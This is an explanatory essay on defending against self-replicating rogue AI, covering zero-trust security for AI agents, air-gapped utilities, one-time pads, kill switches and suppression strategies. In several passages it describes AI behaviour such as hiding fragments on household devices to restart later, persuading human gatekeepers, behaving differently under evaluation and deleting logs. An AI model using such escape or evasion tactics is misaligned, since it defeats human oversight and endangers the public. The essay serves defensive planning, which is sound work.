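The argument that the spread of AI is "almost impossible" to reverse is strongest for model weights. Barnett points out that even a developer who deletes a model cannot prove to a rival government that no copy remains. Running agents are different, because people can find them by what they do.

Suppose a million television boxes are infected and the number doubles every three days. Replacing them all at $55 each would cost $55 million, which is cheap for a global emergency. The difficulty is speed, because defenders would have to clear more than a fifth of the infected devices every day to make the number fall. If they cleared 99% in one day and then stopped, the remaining 10,000 would become a million again in about 20 days, unless someone had also hardened the cleaned devices.

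A population of AI agents could be easier to remove if it needs cooperation among its members to grow. If growth takes several hundred members, defenders only have to push the population below that number and keep it from recruiting more, but if a single agent can grow a population alone, one missed copy is enough to restart it. In either case, somebody could launch a new population from published weights, so defenders would have to keep guarding against new ones even after removing the first.

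Barnett cites a study by RAND, a research organisation, that considered more drastic measures, such as shutting down the global internet or using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics. Even these might fail, since some data centres have shielding. They would also do enormous harm to a society that depends on computers, so growing dependence on AI can make a workable remedy politically impossible before it becomes technically impossible.

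The first self-replicating agents to escape would probably be difficult but not impossible to remove, because they would be slow or conspicuous and defenders could also use AI. If later agents learned to hide, repaired their own failures and moved between many kinds of device, they could pass the point on the invasion curve where eradication is feasible.

Barnett argues that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and so recommends acting early. Early restrictions have drawbacks, but hardening computers is worthwhile even if no replicator ever escapes, because it also keeps out human attackers. Anthropic recommends hardening computers while preparing for a world where replicators "are here to stay", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

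## Does assume-breach security show how to live with uncontained AI?

Organisations preparing for self-replicating AI can borrow from computer security. More than fifteen years ago, many security specialists stopped expecting to keep every attacker out. Under a doctrine called assume breach, they design a system as if an attacker were already inside it. They limit what an intruder can reach, try to detect the intruder quickly and prepare to rebuild afterwards. This is asset protection within a single network, and governments and companies have begun to apply it to AI.

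### Why guarding the perimeter failed

Companies used to protect their networks mainly with firewalls, which filter traffic between the internal network and the internet. An attacker who got past the firewall could often move freely between machines. *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010) compared such a network to an M&M, with a hard shell and a soft centre. Kindervag, an analyst at the research company Forrester, called his alternative "zero trust".

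His main example was Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to the three big American credit bureaus. Cummings had access to clients' passwords, so a firewall was little use against him. A crime ring offered him $60 for each credit report, and he set up a laptop to download them automatically. The downloads continued for two years after he left in 2000, and neither his old employer nor the bureaus noticed. Ford's credit company discovered the scheme in 2002 from its bills and customers' complaints. By then the group had stolen about 30,000 identities.

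Others had reached similar conclusions earlier. Microsoft dates its assume-breach strategy to 2009. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the US standard also known as NIST SP 800-207, mentions American defence work and an industry group that was questioning network boundaries in 2004. It adds that remote work and rented cloud servers have left many organisations with no single perimeter to guard. Even so, The Japan Times (2021) quotes Kindervag as saying people called him crazy in 2010, and reports that agencies and businesses slowly accepted the idea after repeated hacks.

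### One request from start to finish

Suppose Ana, who works in accounts, wants to check an invoice in the supplier payment system. On an old-style network, logging in that morning might have been enough. In the design Rose and colleagues describe, her laptop's request goes to a gateway that controls every connection to the payment system. The gateway forwards the request to a policy engine, a separate program that applies the organisation's access rules.

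Besides checking Ana's password, the engine may require a second proof of identity, such as a code from her phone, and confirm that her laptop has current security updates. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), a draft practical guide, also lists the user's role and location, the sensitivity of the system and whether the request fits the user's usual behaviour as factors to consider. The engine logs its decision. If it approves the request, a third component issues a credential for this session and instructs the gateway to open the connection.

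Least privilege means giving Ana only the access she needs for her task. She can read the invoice but cannot change the supplier's bank details, and she would have to make a new request to open the payroll system.

Segmentation limits the damage if these checks fail. Rose and colleagues compare an ordinary network to an airport, where everyone who has passed security mixes freely in the departure area. They recommend making such areas as small as possible by moving the checks closer to each system. Malware that hijacks Ana's session might then reach the payment system but not the rest of the network.

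Monitoring continues while she works. If her account starts downloading every supplier's records, the engine can close the connection or require new proof of identity.

Few organisations can rebuild their whole network this way at once, so Rose and colleagues advise starting with the most valuable data. Managers must therefore rank their systems, much as conservationists rank islands and forests. Rose and colleagues expect attackers to respond by targeting whatever still relies on the old perimeter.

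Organisations need offline backups, which nobody on the network can alter, and staff who have practised restoring from them, because access checks cannot bring back data that an attacker has destroyed. Microsoft rehearses breaches with full-time "red teams", who attack its live cloud systems using real attackers' methods, and "blue teams", who try to detect and stop them. In 2016 it added a "green team" to remove whole classes of weakness, such as passwords that programmers leave in code.

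Even a complete system can't prevent misuse of the access Ana is allowed. Rose and colleagues accept that someone with a human resources employee's credentials and computer may still be able to open the staff database. Under zero trust, Cummings would probably have lost his access when he left, but many of his earlier requests would have looked like ordinary work.

### Four breaches

In June 2017 a program called NotPetya spread around the world from a hijacked update to Ukrainian accounting software. It demanded payment to unlock files, but paying did not recover them. The American and British governments later blamed Russia, according to *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’* (Meyer, 2018).

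Maersk, the Danish shipping company, lost nearly all of its roughly 150 domain controllers, the servers that check who may log in. The Cipher Brief reports that the company had no backups of them. Only one survived, in Ghana, because a power cut had knocked it offline just before the attack. Maersk used it to rebuild, and reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days.

Maersk's controllers had been copying their data to one another, which is a good defence if a few machines break down. But a program that could reach all of them could destroy every copy, so the most valuable copy was the one on a machine that nobody could connect to.

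Ukraine's grid operators had a different fallback, manual control. In December 2015, intruders who had spent months inside the networks of three electricity distributors remotely opened circuit breakers and cut power to about 225,000 customers. They also damaged equipment that the operators needed to close the breakers from their control rooms. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand, and restored power within about six hours. This worked because the breakers still had manual controls and the companies still employed people who knew how to use them.

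In May 2021, criminals locked computers on the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. They had entered through an old remote-access account that required only a password. The company could not at first rule out that they had also reached the systems that run the pipeline, so it stopped the flow of fuel for five days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Investigators found no sign that the criminals had reached those systems. Segmentation, the separation of the two networks, may well have worked, but nobody could show this quickly enough to keep the pipeline running.

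Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, also shut down its own systems after an attack at the end of August 2025. Its factories made no cars for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, many of them suppliers whose own computers were working normally.

### How much does it help?

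These cases support keeping offline copies and manual fallbacks, but they cannot show how much zero trust reduces harm on average. In IBM's 2022 survey of organisations that had suffered a data breach, the average cost was $4.15 million for those using zero trust and $5.10 million for the rest. This difference of nearly a fifth is weak evidence because organisations that can afford zero trust probably have better security staff too, and IBM sells security products. The survey also left out organisations that avoided a breach, so it may have missed much of the benefit.

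Rose and colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers had not yet developed measures of success for zero trust. In Forrester's *Zero Trust Model*, the analyst Tope Olufon warned in 2025 that zero trust gives a false sense of security if nobody tests it under realistic conditions.

The case for segmentation is stronger in theory. Suppose a company divides 10,000 computers into 100 equal segments, and from each segment an intruder enters, it gets into an average of *r* others before staff shut it out. If *r* is 0.5, the intruder reaches 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2 segments on average, or 200 computers. If *r* is 0.9, the total is almost ten segments. If *r* is above 1, the intruder can spread through much of the network, as a virus does in a growing epidemic.

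### Treating AI as an insider

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) is the most detailed official attempt to apply these ideas to AI. ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, wrote it with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The US agency CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

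One of its scenarios resembles the Cummings case. A company lets an AI agent handle purchasing, gives it broad access to finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can alter contracts and approve payments through it. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

The agencies would put the agent through much the same procedure as Ana. Each agent gets its own cryptographic identity, and a policy engine checks that identity and the agent's permissions on every request. Credentials expire when the task ends. Agents cannot write to the logs that record what they do. A person has to approve actions that would have serious consequences or be hard to undo, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions those are.

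The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. But they note that agents increasingly support critical work in infrastructure and defence, so some organisations are probably using them for much riskier tasks than the agencies advise.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a similar argument in October in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). He proposes treating every advanced model as an insider risk, whether or not it is malicious, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. He would place the controls on a model outside it, following a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) highlights his proposal that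 an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

Microsoft sells both AI and security software, so Nadella has a commercial reason to argue that companies can use untrustworthy models safely with the right controls. But government agencies, which sell neither, had recommended many of the same controls five months earlier.

### What the doctrine takes for granted

Recovery from a breach usually depends on a clean copy to rebuild from, monitoring that staff can trust, enough time to respond, and the ability to remove the intruder. AI outside the network makes some of these conditions harder to meet, while AI that also works inside it, as staff do, threatens all of them.

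An offline backup that predates the intrusion is as useful against an AI intruder as against a human one. If the intruder has been inside for six months and the company keeps backups for only three, every copy may contain the intruder's changes. The problem is harder when an AI agent has been writing the company's software for a year, because staff may have no recent copy that the agent did not help to make.

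Nobody can certify that the model itself is clean, either. Nadella points out that engineers cannot trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend being able to return an agent to "known-good" behaviour, but warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. So an earlier version that passed its tests could have the same hidden fault as the one it replaces.

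Monitoring is also harder to trust when AI does some of it. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious employee asks an agent to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that attackers might trick software agents that help run a network's security.

Nadella recommends that companies use one model to check another, but he warns that the result may be "nested black boxes" that nobody understands. The benefit depends on the two models making different mistakes. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in one task out of 1,000. If an independent checker misses 5% of these actions, one gets through in every 20,000 tasks. If the checker runs on the same model as the agent and misses half of them, one gets through in every 2,000 tasks.

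People may also run out of time. In 2010 Kindervag described attackers who worked slowly over months or years to avoid notice. ASD's ACSC (2026) reports that attackers now use AI to develop attacks faster and launch them at scale. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google described an AI agent that read security patches, worked out how to exploit the flaws they fixed, and broke into a server with no human directing it. In the segmentation example, an intruder that works four times as fast raises *r* from 0.5 to 2 unless the defenders speed up too.

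Some defences already run at machine speed, such as gateways that refuse requests automatically, but unclear cases still go to people, and agents could produce a great many of them. Suppose a company handles a million requests a day and its monitoring flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Checking those roughly 1,000 false alarms, at five minutes each, takes ten or eleven full-time staff. If agents raise the number of requests a hundredfold, the company needs more than 1,000 people, or it has to let software judge the alarms.

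Removing an intruder is worth less if it soon comes back. If intruders enter a network after 30 clean days on average and take five days to remove, then by the formula for refuges the network is compromised about 14% of the time. If AI replicating outside the network shortens the average clean spell to one day, the figure rises to 83%. Rebuilding from backups would then achieve little unless the company also closed the route the intruder used.

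Removing an AI that does essential work is a different problem, because the organisation depends on it. Nadella's emergency brake works only if stopping is safe. Colonial Pipeline and Jaguar Land Rover both made this kind of emergency stop, at great cost. Nadella's advice that no important outcome should depend on a single model would help, though not if every available model had the same fault. A company that wants to be able to switch off its AI should probably keep people who can run its essential operations without it, as Ukraine's grid operators could, and have them practise.

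### Is a model like an employee?

The comparison with human intruders works well in one respect, because zero trust does not require anyone to know what an intruder wants, or even whether it is a person. The US standard treats both people and software as "subjects" that request access, and a gateway can refuse a request for payroll records whether it comes from a bribed clerk, a worm or a confused agent. Zero trust therefore has to work faster against AI that stays outside the network, but it needs few new ideas. Most of the work would also help against human criminals.

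The comparison is much less reliable for AI on the inside. Kindervag wanted security staff to "stop trusting packets as if they were people", and calling a model an insider could encourage the same mistake. Employers can check a person's references, and most employees fear prison (Cummings got 14 years), but neither safeguard has a clear equivalent for a model. ASD's ACSC and its partners accept that rules made for people do not always work for AI agents.

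Human insiders also tend to act alone or in small groups, and bribing one clerk does not corrupt the others. A thousand agents running the same model share its weaknesses, so a message that tricks one may trick them all. The agents may also cooperate, as those in the Hugging Face break-in did.

Least privilege may be the hardest part to apply to AI agents. Ana's job changes slowly, so her manager can list the access she needs. But companies often want agents for work that nobody has specified in detail. An agent with narrow permissions may be unable to do that work, while one with broad permissions can cross the boundaries that segmentation was meant to create. Neely proposes copying banks, which do not let even a brilliant analyst sign for the treasury account. That works as long as the signer has the time and knowledge to refuse, but a signer who receives hundreds of payments an hour from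 an agent won't have time to check them.

Zero trust also applies only within the organisation. Rose and colleagues point out that a company cannot impose its internal rules on customers or the general public, so it can do nothing about an infected television box in somebody's home. Asset protection normally leaves the outside undefended, but few organisations are as self-contained as an island. A hospital with excellent security still needs electricity, telephones and deliveries from companies that may be much less secure.

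## What would defended critical systems look like if AI spread could not be reversed?

If self-replicating AI became established outside anyone's control, governments and companies would have to choose what to defend. People need electricity, water, food, health care and a way to pay for things, and a government needs to reach its officials and the public. Weapons and the means of making pathogens also need defending, because an AI that controlled them could kill people far away.

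These assets should fail in different ways. A waterworks that loses contact with its control room should keep pumping, but a machine that makes DNA to order should stop, since few people suffer if it stays off for a week. Defenders can therefore restrict a pathogen laboratory much more tightly than a hospital.

Electricity is probably the first service to protect because all the other services use it. It also powers the data centres that a rogue AI might depend on, so governments may want to be able to cut it off as well as protect it.

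### Limits that intelligence cannot remove

*Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, a 2025 paper by the RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater, proposed defences that would not depend on outthinking an AI. They argue that even a superintelligence has to work within the limits of computation, information and physics. Some calculations take too many steps for any computer to finish. A message that contains no information about a secret cannot reveal it, however clever the reader, and software cannot open a valve that has no motor. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and do not claim that a perfect defence is possible.

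In one example, Alice wants to send Bob a message that AIvan, a hostile AI, is trying to read. AIvan's assumed capabilities grow step by step, and Alice and Bob add a layer of defence each time.

AIvan can find encryption keys stored on a connected computer, so Alice and Bob move theirs offline. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that can reveal what it is doing, so they put it inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. Because AIvan might then attack the mathematics behind the encryption, perhaps with a quantum computer, Alice and Bob switch to post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist quantum computers. In case AIvan can break those too, they use a one-time pad.

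A one-time pad is a string of random letters or numbers, as long as the message, that Alice and Bob share in advance and use only once. Suppose Alice wants to tell Bob to OPEN a valve, and the pad is XMCK. She numbers the letters from 0 to 25 and adds each letter of the pad to the matching letter of the message, starting again at A after Z. This turns OPEN into LBGX. AIvan intercepts LBGX but cannot tell that the message was OPEN, because the pad TUME would have turned SHUT into the same letters and was exactly as likely as XMCK. Every four-letter message fits some equally likely pad, so AIvan learns only the length, regardless of computing power.

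A message that controls a valve needs protection from tampering as well as secrecy. If AIvan guesses that the message is OPEN, it can change LBGX to PTWD, and Bob will read SHUT. Alice therefore has to add a tag that Bob can check. She computes it from another shared secret, which she also uses only once. With a suitable design, AIvan's chance of forging the tag depends on the lengths of the tag and the message, however powerful its computer is.

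A pad also uses up one byte of key for every byte sent. A utility that sends 10,000 commands a day, each of 200 bytes, needs 2 megabytes of key a day, so a one-terabyte drive delivered by hand would last more than a thousand years. Ordinary internet traffic would need far more, so pads make sense only for a few important links.

The proof covers only the message. Somebody still has to generate truly random numbers, carry the drive and guard it. In the most extreme part of RAND's scenario, AIvan invents new physics, and an AI that could read a drive through the wall of a cage would not need to break the pad. Vermeer and Heitzenrater make the more modest claim that each layer uses up AIvan's time, computing power or energy, and gives the defenders another chance to notice.

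### What AI did to cryptography in 2026

Most encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody has proved to be hard. Cryptographers trust these problems because many people have looked for fast ways to solve them and failed. Those failures are weaker evidence now that AI solves problems that people had been unable to solve for decades.

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Computer scientists had assumed under this hypothesis that, in the worst cases of a logic problem called 3-SAT, each added variable multiplies the work by at least some fixed factor. The refutation supplies a method whose work eventually grows more slowly. It does not break a cipher by itself, but CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, mentions that researchers have used it to attack structured lattices in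 new ways on ordinary computers.

Structured lattices underlie the main post-quantum standards. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and encryption based on it is secure because certain points are hard to find. A structured lattice has extra algebraic patterns, which make encryption more efficient but give attackers something to exploit. In November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits these patterns.

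Cryptographers took notice because the new algorithm slows the growth in work as the lattice gets larger. If attacking a lattice of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the work from 2²⁵⁶ steps to 2⁵¹². With the new algorithm, the work grows roughly as *n* raised to the power log *n*, so the same doubling raises it only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, ignoring constants.

However, the constants are enormous. CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, much worse than older attacks that are already impractical. The standards also keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding components, so the speed-up does not apply to them directly. Still, CIRG expects the attack to improve.

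Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organisations that already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change is more likely to expose their data. On 3 December, NIST (2026), the US agency that issues the standards, said it remained confident in them. It urged organisations still using older encryption to switch faster, starting with critical systems, and called for a review of its own projections.

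The National Security Agency (NSA) had made a similar call the day before. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the call followed private warnings from leading AI companies, and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. For a utility, this threatens information that stays useful to an attacker for decades, such as a substation plan, but not short-lived information such as an order to open a valve.

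CIRG recommends combining two cryptographic schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. It also recommends designing systems so that staff can replace a broken scheme quickly. Combining schemes is like keeping a species in refuges of different designs. It fails if one discovery breaks both schemes, just as the refuges fail if one threat can get into all of them.

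The table sorts the main safeguards by what they depend on. Secret sharing, in the fourth row, splits a key among several people so that any group smaller than a set minimum learns nothing about the key.

| Safeguard | What it depends on | Effect of the 2026 results |
|---|---|---|
| Older public-key encryption | Unproved hardness, which a large quantum computer would defeat | More urgent to replace |
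| Structured-lattice standards | Unproved hardness | Weaker in theory, not yet in practice |
| Unstructured lattices | Unproved hardness | Some new support |
| One-time pads and secret sharing | Proof, if the secrets are random and stay secret | None |
| Missing cables and manual valves | Physical arrangement | None |

Only the last two rows would survive an AI that could solve any mathematical problem quickly, and both still need people to guard them.

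### From impossible to extremely costly

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) extends the RAND approach from messages to whole societies. Planning a response is pointless once regaining control of an AI is impossible, so the aim is to ensure beforehand that regaining control stays possible, even if extremely costly. Gruetzemacher suggests listing the conditions that keep recovery possible and engineering each one so that an AI cannot remove it.

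One defense would be a physical switch, operated by people, that could rapidly shut down all large-scale power generation and distribution and that no cyberattack could bypass. Restarting the power would require two people to prove their identity in person. An AI could do great harm by tricking the operators into using the switch, so they would need a way to confirm the order without using the network.

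Robots could also be designed to stop working unless they regularly receive an authorisation from a station that people control. The check would sit in the hardware or its built-in code, where other software could not override it. If each authorisation lasted a week, a hijacked robot could keep going for up to a week after the station cut it off. A shorter period would reduce that risk, but a fault at the station would then stop farm and hospital robots sooner. The authorisations would normally rely on digital signatures, which are secure only if certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and nobody has proved that they are. A robot could avoid this dependence by carrying a store of one-time codes instead.

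Gruetzemacher accepts that both examples need much more technical detail and that it is unclear who could manage such a large exercise. The paper also recommends regulating equipment for making pathogens, which would hinder terrorists as well as AI.

These measures make up the first of two kinds of resilience in the framework. The second is resilience to a government's own emergency measures. Gruetzemacher calls these emergency measures "containment", though they aim to stop an AI by cutting off what it runs on. They range from isolating a single data centre, through cutting networks, to shutting down a country's power. As a rule, a government should use one only when the AI threatens at least as much damage as the measure would cause. Food stocks, medicine supplies and backup power reduce that damage, so leaders can act sooner. They also make the threat of a long shutdown more credible,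 because a country that would starve after two weeks without networks can hardly threaten to turn them off for a month.

Gruetzemacher thinks both kinds of resilience would also deter an AI from trying to take over, because it would be less sure of success. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) doubts that a rogue AI can be deterred at all, because sanctions, legal liability and even force may have no effect on a system that can copy itself and secure its own computers and energy. But that objection applies mainly to threats of punishment. An AI that plans has a reason to avoid an attack that is likely to fail, whether or not it fears retaliation. Gruetzemacher notes that an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon is an exception, because it has little to lose.

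### A water company cut off from the internet

A hypothetical water company supplies 75 million litres a day to 300,000 people from one treatment works, through 40 pumping stations. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in critical infrastructure, recommends limiting AI wherever an action is dangerous or hard to undo. People should be able to see what the AI does, reverse it and take over.

A water company would start by disconnecting its pumps and treatment equipment from the internet, its offices and suppliers who do maintenance remotely. Billing could stay online, because a false bill would not make the water unsafe. The treatment works could send out readings through a data diode, a fibre link with only a transmitter at the works and only a receiver at the other end, so no data can come back. AI in the offices could study the readings and suggest changes, which a person would enter at the works.

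Physical limits can reduce the harm from a bad suggestion. If a chlorine pump is too small to add more than 4 milligrams a litre, nobody can use it to exceed the World Health Organization's guideline of 5. The pump could still add too little, so staff would have to test the water by hand.

Running the system by hand would take about 24 extra people. If each pumping station needs two 45-minute visits a day, including travel, the visits take 60 hours a day, or ten people with six productive hours each. Covering weekends raises that to 14. Keeping two operators at the works day and night takes about ten more. The company could train office staff for some of these jobs instead of hiring for all of them, but those staff would have to practise. *SoK* recommends exercises in which staff run a system with part of it out of action.

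Software updates and new controllers would still have to cross the boundary. Updates would arrive on a disk, and staff would check the supplier's signature and test each one on a spare controller for a few weeks. A malicious update that stayed inactive for longer than that would pass the test, so the company should install only the updates it needs. New controllers also contain software, so the company could stockpile older ones, or use relays and float switches that contain no software.

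Staff enter and leave every day, as care workers did in 2020, and would leave their phones and laptops outside. Contractors are a bigger risk because they connect their own equipment at several utilities. If contractors plug in a laptop three times a week, 1% of their laptops are compromised, and each connection by a compromised laptop has a 10% chance of infecting the controls, the utility can expect a breach about every six years. If AI spreading outside raises the compromised share to 20%, it can expect one about every 17 weeks. Allowing only one connection a month, with checks that cut the chance of infection to 1%, would reduce that to one about every 42 years.

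The company could run alone only until its first essential supply ran out. At a dose of 2 milligrams a litre, it uses 150 kilograms of chlorine a day, so 6 tonnes would last 40 days. If the grid failed as well, pumping might take 12,000 litres of diesel a day, and a 60,000-litre tank would last only five days. Storing enough diesel for 40 days would take eight times that capacity. The company might do better to ask the power operator to reconnect it first, or to plan to supply less water.

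The company would be somewhat less efficient and much slower to find and fix problems. Sensors connected to a control room can report contamination within minutes, whereas tests every 12 hours find it after six hours on average. Leaks would run for longer, and specialists could no longer fix faults remotely in the middle of the night. In a year with no rogue AI, customers would pay more for a slightly worse service.

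A power company would find this harder, because supply has to match demand from second to second. Automatic controls at each generator can do some of the balancing without a network. But a region that separates from the national grid may have to cut off some customers to keep the rest supplied, and it should decide which ones beforehand.

### Would the barriers hold?

Critics of the RAND paper object that people have already beaten many of the barriers it relies on. Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached machines that had no internet connection, probably on USB drives. A Faraday cage doesn't protect a secret that someone carries out of it. They therefore reject RAND's suggestion that many existing safeguards might already keep out a superintelligence.

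Critics are right about existing safeguards. But Stuxnet got in because people kept carrying files across the air gap, and a system with fewer crossings would have been harder to reach. A more general objection is that every complex system has a fatal flaw and a superintelligence will find it. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) replies that the AI must also get the information and access it needs to exploit the flaw, and act before the defenders respond, and that how hard this is depends on the system. This is a good answer in principle, but it does not help a utility that has never tested how hard its own system would be to take over.

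People may be the easiest way into a defended system. In role-playing experiments, Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI that tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it, and he often won. Each gatekeeper could release the AI without anyone else's approval. Vermeer and Heitzenrater recommend requiring several people to act together, because each attempt at persuasion may fail and may expose the AI.

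Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of persuading a guard on each attempt and a 45% chance of being reported, and tries again if neither happens. It would eventually persuade a lone guard 18% of the time. If three people have to agree and a single report locks the system, its chance falls to about 0.6%. Secret sharing could let any three of five people act, so that one person's illness does not stop the work. This would not help the AI, which would still have to persuade three people before anyone reported it.

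The calculation assumes that the guards judge independently. A convincing forged order from a minister might fool all three, so at least one of them should have to confirm orders in person. Making the controls wait a day before carrying out a dangerous command would also give somebody time to cancel it.

Time is a more serious problem. The critics point out that RAND's approach needs repeated, thorough security reviews, which could take years, while AI might improve much faster. Old equipment makes this worse, because a utility that replaces 5% of its controllers a year takes 20 years to replace them all. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a warning that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. Disconnecting a controller is much quicker than replacing it, so utilities should start by finding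 out what they can unplug without interrupting service. They should also buy only equipment whose encryption they can change.

Defenders may also have to use AI to keep up with an AI attacker. The water company keeps its AI outside the controls, which works because water quality usually changes over hours. A payment network has to judge transactions in a fraction of a second, so any AI that screens them has to work inside the network. The network could still limit how much money the AI can release without a person's approval.

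### Could isolated services keep a society going?

A water company with 40 days of chlorine still needs someone to make more. If a society needs six services, and each has an independent 95% chance of lasting through an emergency, the chance that all six last is only 74%. But the services depend on one another, so a long power cut could stop most of them at once.

Gruetzemacher expects that losing networks for days could cause severe supply shortages, because modern supply chains rely heavily on them. Researchers have worked out ways to feed people after a global catastrophe, but according to Gruetzemacher no state has acted on that work. Medicines are another weak point, because even a hospital with its own generator cannot make insulin.

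A control system can be isolated without isolating the economy. Trucks can still deliver chlorine to a waterworks that blocks all incoming data, and the driver can bring a paper invoice. Services that consist mainly of exchanging data, such as payments, are the hardest to isolate. Cash works for groceries but not for most trade between companies, so banks would need a simpler network with limited functions, perhaps one that settles accounts once a day.

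The critics also doubt that anyone can protect everything an AI might turn into a weapon, from chemical plants to self-driving cars. New kinds of weapon would be even harder to prepare for. This is probably the strongest objection, because defending power and water does not protect people from an engineered disease. Defences for essential services are worth much less if the means of making pathogens stay poorly guarded.

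Even so, the critics see one large advantage in RAND's approach. A well-defended waterworks would be hard to attack with any AI, whoever launched it. By contrast, a developer can align its own model, but others can remove the safeguards once the model is published.

### Defending assets or hunting rogue systems

A government could instead concentrate on suppression, continually removing rogue AI wherever it appears. In the RAND study of drastic measures mentioned earlier, Vermeer concludes that none is likely to be reliable once a rogue AI has spread around the world. Besides internet shutdowns, he considers "hunter/killer" AI, which would seek out and destroy rogue systems, and "digital vermin", programs that would multiply quickly and use up the computing power a rogue AI needs. Both are speculative. Gruetzemacher adds that a hunter would probably need as much freedom as the AI it hunted,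 which could leave defenders with two systems to control.

A rogue AI could also hide from the search. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, it leaves pieces of itself on many household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that the emergency is over, the program reassembles the pieces and restarts the AI. Cutting off networks indefinitely or replacing the hardware would deal with this, but few governments would do either unless the damage was already close to catastrophic.

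Ordinary suppression is more promising. Security companies can remove infected software, repair the flaws that let it spread and warn the owners of affected devices. This would help even if some rogue AI survived. If it reduced the share of compromised laptops from 20% to 5%, the water company with its original three connections a week would suffer a breach about every 67 weeks instead of every 17. Every other utility would benefit too, including those that cannot afford good defences.

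Suppression and asset protection therefore work best together, as they did against COVID-19. They conflict when suppression means switching off something that people need. In that case, essential services should be defended before the shutdown begins. If a water company can run without outside networks for 40 days, a government can cut those networks for 40 days without cutting off the water. A government that starts with the shutdown may have to reverse it before it has found every copy of the AI.

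### What governments have prepared

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (July 2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues found that governments had no common framework for analysing or responding to loss of control, and no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommended a shared definition, agreed warning signs and better coordination between countries.

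Governments have since done some of the groundwork. The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026 describes ways for organisations to limit what AI agents can do. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes incident response and societal resilience among its research priorities. A companion report adds principles for managing AI agents, such as being able to interrupt them.

Cryptography has firmer deadlines. NSA (2026) announced measures under Executive Order 14412 to protect US national security systems from quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency's standards for those systems set a deadline of 1 January 2027. Officials saw no immediate threat but told organisations to make algorithms easy to replace. These rules cover military and intelligence systems, so they do not bind ordinary water companies.

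It is harder to tell how well governments could keep services going through a long shutdown. According to Gruetzemacher, the US Department of Homeland Security is responsible for societal resilience, but the public cannot tell whether its plans would survive a nationwide loss of critical infrastructure. Some plans are probably secret for good reasons, but a government could still publish exercise results, such as how many water companies ran by hand for a week, without revealing where each one is weak.

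The cost may be easier to justify if resilience also helps in less extreme cases. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI incidents may become a normal part of life, and that countries that handle them well could gain more from AI over time than those that adopt it first. This argument does not depend on a rogue superintelligence.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* calls for dedicated response teams, with resources in place before a malicious AI escapes. It also proposes studying rogue AI on a machine with no network connection. The paper notes a problem with planning in public, which is that developers train models on published text, including discussions of how to detect and stop those models. This is another reason to prefer defences that still work when the attacker knows about them.
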